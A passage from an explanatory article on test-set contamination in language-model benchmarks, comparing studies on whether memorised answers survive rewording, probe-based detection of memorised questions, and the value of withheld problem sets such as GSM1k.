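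The 8 points may leave out some memorisation, because rewording doesn't always remove its effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH's test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, even for models that had seen 316 copies.

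But Singh (2026) found in *LeakScale* that the benefit of seeing a benchmark's answers in training can persist after the questions are reworded. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible options. The correct option was arbitrary, so a model could only guess unless it had learned the answer in training. Singh then trained pairs of copies of two models, giving one copy in each pair the answers to half of the tasks and the other copy the answers to the rest. This let each task serve as its own control. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points with the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording.

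The tasks probably explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution, and could do so only when the prompt used the exact words they had memorised. Singh's models needed only one fact, which was just as useful when the question was reworded. Rewording is therefore a better test for memorised solutions than for memorised answers, and variants with a changed answer, like those in *MATH-Perturb*, are a safer choice.

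Examining a model's internals doesn't yet solve these problems. Braun trained probes to tell possibly memorised questions from new ones, controlling for differences in the text. Braun found no sign of contamination with this method, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with each question appearing once or twice in the training data.

Braun recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random part of their problems before publication. The public and withheld problems would then differ only by chance, even in features nobody had thought to measure. Zhang and colleagues had to commission their matching set, GSM1k, years after GSM8K came out, at a cost of about $180,000, and still describe the two as similar rather than identical. A withheld set can also leak once testers start sending its questions to a company's model, so Zhang and colleagues kept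 a few extra problems out of GSM1k to compare it with if it leaked.
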